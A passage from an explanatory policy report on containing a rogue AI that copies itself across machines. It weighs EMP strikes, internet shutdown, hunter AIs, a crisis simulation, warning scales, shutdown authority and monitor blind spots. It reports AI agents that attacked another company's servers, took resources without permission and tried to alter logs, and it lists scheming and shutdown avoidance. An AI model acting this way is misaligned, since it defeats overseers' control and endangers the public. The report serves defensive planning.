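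One option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, and longer wires would pick up more. 500 volts might be enough to destroy the small components connected to the antenna. Above a certain size, a larger bomb doesn't make the pulse much stronger.

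The pulse from a single detonation might affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of those would receive more than 75% of the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering 10% of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them.

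Buildings also weaken the pulse. One with metal siding and no windows can reduce it tenfold, which would cut the 500 volts in the example to 50. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded, so a pulse could damage hospitals and homes more than the data centres where the AI was running. An unplugged drive with a stored copy might also survive, because the damage depends partly on whether a device has power.

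The attack could also cripple the electricity grid, along with the computers and telephones people would need to fight what was left of the AI. Other countries might mistake it for the start of a nuclear war and strike back. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that authorities who know where the AI is running would do better to cut the power there. This seems to me decisive against the idea in most cases, because defenders would need to know the AI's location to aim the attack, and if they knew it they could use the safer method.

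### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer's second option would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate. He considers three ways to do it.

The first option is to disrupt internet routing. The internet consists of many separate networks, which exchange announcements of the addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew these announcements together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of those providers are probably based outside the United States, so the US government couldn't simply order them to do it. Automatic systems might also reverse such a large change, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

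Another way is to disable the domain name system, which translates names such as "example.com" into numerical addresses. Its 13 root servers are run by twelve organisations, of which nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. That makes the system easier to disable than routing. But other servers keep local copies of the records, so most lookups would probably continue to work for about a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses it needs and use those instead of names.

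The remaining option is to physically disconnect the internet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. It wouldn't disconnect everyone, because satellites, connections within countries and companies' private networks would remain. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown infeasible with today's infrastructure. It would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly every country would have to agree.

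Any internet shutdown that contained the AI would do enormous harm, because payments, emergency services and industrial control systems rely on the internet. The copies would also remain on their machines, and people would have to coordinate the search for them without the internet.

A shutdown therefore lowers both the copying rate and the removal rate. Suppose the copies multiply at 0.35 per day and defenders remove them at 0.25. If a shutdown reduces copying by 90% and removal by 80%, the population starts to shrink but takes about a month and a half to halve. If removal also falls by 90%, the population keeps growing slowly.

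The benefit of a network shutdown depends a lot on the kind of copies running. An agent that sends its requests to a remote provider stops working when its connection fails, and so does a model split across TV boxes in different homes. A copy with all its weights on one machine can keep running and might resume spreading when the connection returns. Defenders would need to know how common such copies were before deciding whether a shutdown was worthwhile.

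### AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to use specialised AI tools against the rogue AI, and he describes two designs. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. This would lower its copying rate by leaving it fewer machines to spread to. "Hunter/killer AI" would enter infected machines and delete the rogue copies, which would raise the removal rate.

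Both designs would need strong hacking skills and the ability to adapt. Vermeer thinks the hacking skills would probably be available in a world that had already produced a dangerous rogue AI. He is less sure that people could keep control of a hunter without making it too weak to win. A built-in off switch would help people shut the hunter down afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. The hunter's owners could give it whole data centres, which would be an important advantage over a rogue AI that had to scavenge for hardware.

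Using a self-spreading program to hunt down copies of another has a small precedent. In August 2003 a worm called Welchia spread through Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw they both used. It removed some copies of Blaster, but generated so much traffic that it disrupted Air Canada's check-in and the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Welchia was programmed to delete itself in 2004. An expiry date like this works without any message from an operator, though a hunter that rewrites its own code might lose it.

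Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. They would damage infrastructure less if they worked as planned, but if they didn't, defenders would have two self-copying AI populations to remove. The tools would also have to enter machines whose owners hadn't agreed to it. This has a limited legal precedent in the United States, where a court allowed the FBI in 2021 to delete malicious code from hundreds of hacked email servers without first asking their owners.

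Vermeer suggests that governments could combine the options, using AI tools first, internet restrictions next and nuclear pulses only as a last resort. The tools would probably travel over the same internet as the rogue AI, so a badly timed shutdown could cut them off as well. He concludes that the existing options may not be effective against an AI that has spread around the world, and that governments need to prevent such a spread and plan together before a crisis.

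### What players did in a simulated crisis

Some players turned to the same drastic measures in an exercise that Vermeer helped to run. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a two-hour game called "Robot Insurgency", in which players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. One week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

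The players' first problem was that they couldn't safely respond until they knew who had attacked. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation, including around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading. They couldn't easily do both, because mobilising against China might destroy the cooperation they would need a week later.

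The Hugging Face incident shows how this confusion could arise. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks readers to imagine that the model had belonged to a Chinese company, and writes, "This would be an international crisis." OpenAI could identify its own agents from its internal records. With an open-weight model, investigators who knew which company trained it would still know very little about who had started the copy, or whether anyone had.

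The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would give investigators time without committing the country to a military response. Isolating a data centre could still do harm if a hospital relied on it.

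Smith and colleagues found that players in every session wanted to shut down the riskiest systems but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or what side effects a shutdown would have. Private companies, some of them foreign, owned many of the systems. Fear of further attacks pushed the players towards more aggressive action, even when it would be disruptive.

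After learning about the rogue AI, players proposed responses ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in one session realised that they might not be able to trust the telephone network while coordinating a response, so they wanted secure communications that would work without it. Players in all sessions wanted backups for essential services. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more broadly for treating resilience as a core part of national AI strategy.

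Some of them thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could become dangerous, while others feared that civilians would wreck systems needed for the recovery.

The game is better evidence of what officials would ask than of which answers would work. Of the 50 places in the four sessions, 17 went to current or former government officials and 33 to analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The designers decided in advance that a rogue AI was responsible and that it had already spread very widely. A real outbreak on a few thousand machines might leave officials with more options but might also get much less of their attention.

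### Deciding when an incident is an emergency

A response plan needs a clear threshold for when to start it, but Somani and colleagues found none for loss-of-control incidents. AI companies' safety frameworks also differ on how to escalate one. They recommend that companies write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider compulsory incident reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. On 27 June, an escalation procedure might have sent the decision about OpenAI's evaluation to someone more senior than the on-call staff.

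The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a scale of warning levels. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. They list seven behaviours to look for:

- scheming, which means secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of people
- deception
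- attempts to avoid shutdown or correction
- obtaining resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- gradual changes in a system's behaviour after release.

The levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any of these behaviours, to 5, where controls have failed and the harm is widespread.

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests |
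| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same behaviour |
| 3 | Repeated incidents in real use, or two or more behaviours together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs on a large scale |

The scale also marks a threshold beyond which nobody can restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures.

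The Hugging Face incident is hard to place on the scale. The agents were taking part in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1. But they attacked another company's working servers, obtained resources without permission and tried to alter logs, which could justify level 3 or 4. If officials could reasonably read the incident either way, they might lose valuable time arguing about the level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't take a position on the current level.

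The scale would also be more useful for this threat if it measured spread. A deceptive AI in one locked data centre may be less urgent than a less deceptive one that doubles every two days on rented servers. Responders would need to estimate how many copies there are, how fast they multiply, how many of their hosts cooperate and whether the copies carry their own weights. A clear early trigger could be a confirmed copy running on somebody else's machine and setting up others without human direction. If responders waited for measurable harm, they would face many more copies.

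The level descriptions also don't assign anyone the job of acting. A useful plan would name a person for each level and specify what that person may do before senior officials have met. Someone at a low level might be allowed to save evidence and pause one company's evaluation, while someone at a higher level might be allowed to disconnect a data centre for a limited time, with a review soon afterwards. Time limits matter because officials could misuse emergency powers or keep a shutdown going after the danger has passed.

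### Who could order everyone to stop?

At present, no single authority could order a simultaneous shutdown across all companies and countries. The closest equivalent is emergency shutdown within each company. Scribner reports that OpenAI wants to add "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" to its current system, in which staff respond to alerts. Automatic shutdown could prevent another delay like the one that began on 27 June, but it would make false alarms more disruptive.

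Anthropic has focused more on whether AI monitors can detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown. In one of its tests, monitors had ten chances to catch each of 40 specially designed attacks. They missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. If a monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack on each try, it would miss all ten times in only about one in a thousand cases. The misses were therefore mostly blind spots that running the same monitor again wouldn't fix. Defenders would need a different kind of monitor, especially when every copy behaves the same way.

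Companies can also disconnect customers from their own services, as cloud firms regularly do with spammers. But no company can order a competitor to do the same, and each may hesitate to go first, because closing a profitable service loses customers while the copies move to competitors. An agreement made in advance would help, especially if it protected companies from lawsuits when they acted on a credible warning that turned out to be wrong.

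Governments can compel companies on their own territory, but their powers come from laws written for other purposes. A 1934 US communications law allows the president to close wire-communication facilities during a war or threat of war. It is uncertain how far this power covers the modern internet, let alone a data centre. Courts can issue warrants against particular machines, but this is slower. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market, but that doesn't delete copies that have already escaped. China's government has wide powers over its own companies and can restrict network communications in an emergency, though not on servers in other countries.

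Chips that stop working without a valid licence could in theory shut down machines in many countries at once. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed such chips in 2024, but Scribner notes that it believes existing versions would need better protection against sophisticated tampering. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate so that every one of those chips included the mechanism.

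The United States and China took a smaller step in September 2026, when the United States announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents. The players in Robot Insurgency had asked for such a back channel, and it could reduce the risk that one country mistakes an escaped AI for an attack by the other. It does not let either government order a shutdown in the other's territory. Neither government appears to have explained publicly who would answer an urgent message, what evidence the message should contain or how quickly the other side should act.

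Those details could decide whether a joint shutdown works. In the earlier example with two countries, a one-week delay between their shutdowns undid the effort. The two governments could agree beforehand on a shared format for indicators, a time limit for isolating suspicious data centres, and a rule against reconnecting them until both had finished searching.

Rival governments trying to shut down the copies together would have to trust each other to some extent. One might suspect that a false warning was a trick to make it switch off its own data centres while its rival's kept running. Each side could ask for evidence it can check for itself, such as a sample of the copy's scaffold or a list of infected machines on its own territory. Electricity use might help confirm that a large data centre had really shut down. Neither government would have an equally simple test for thousands of small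 machines in private homes.
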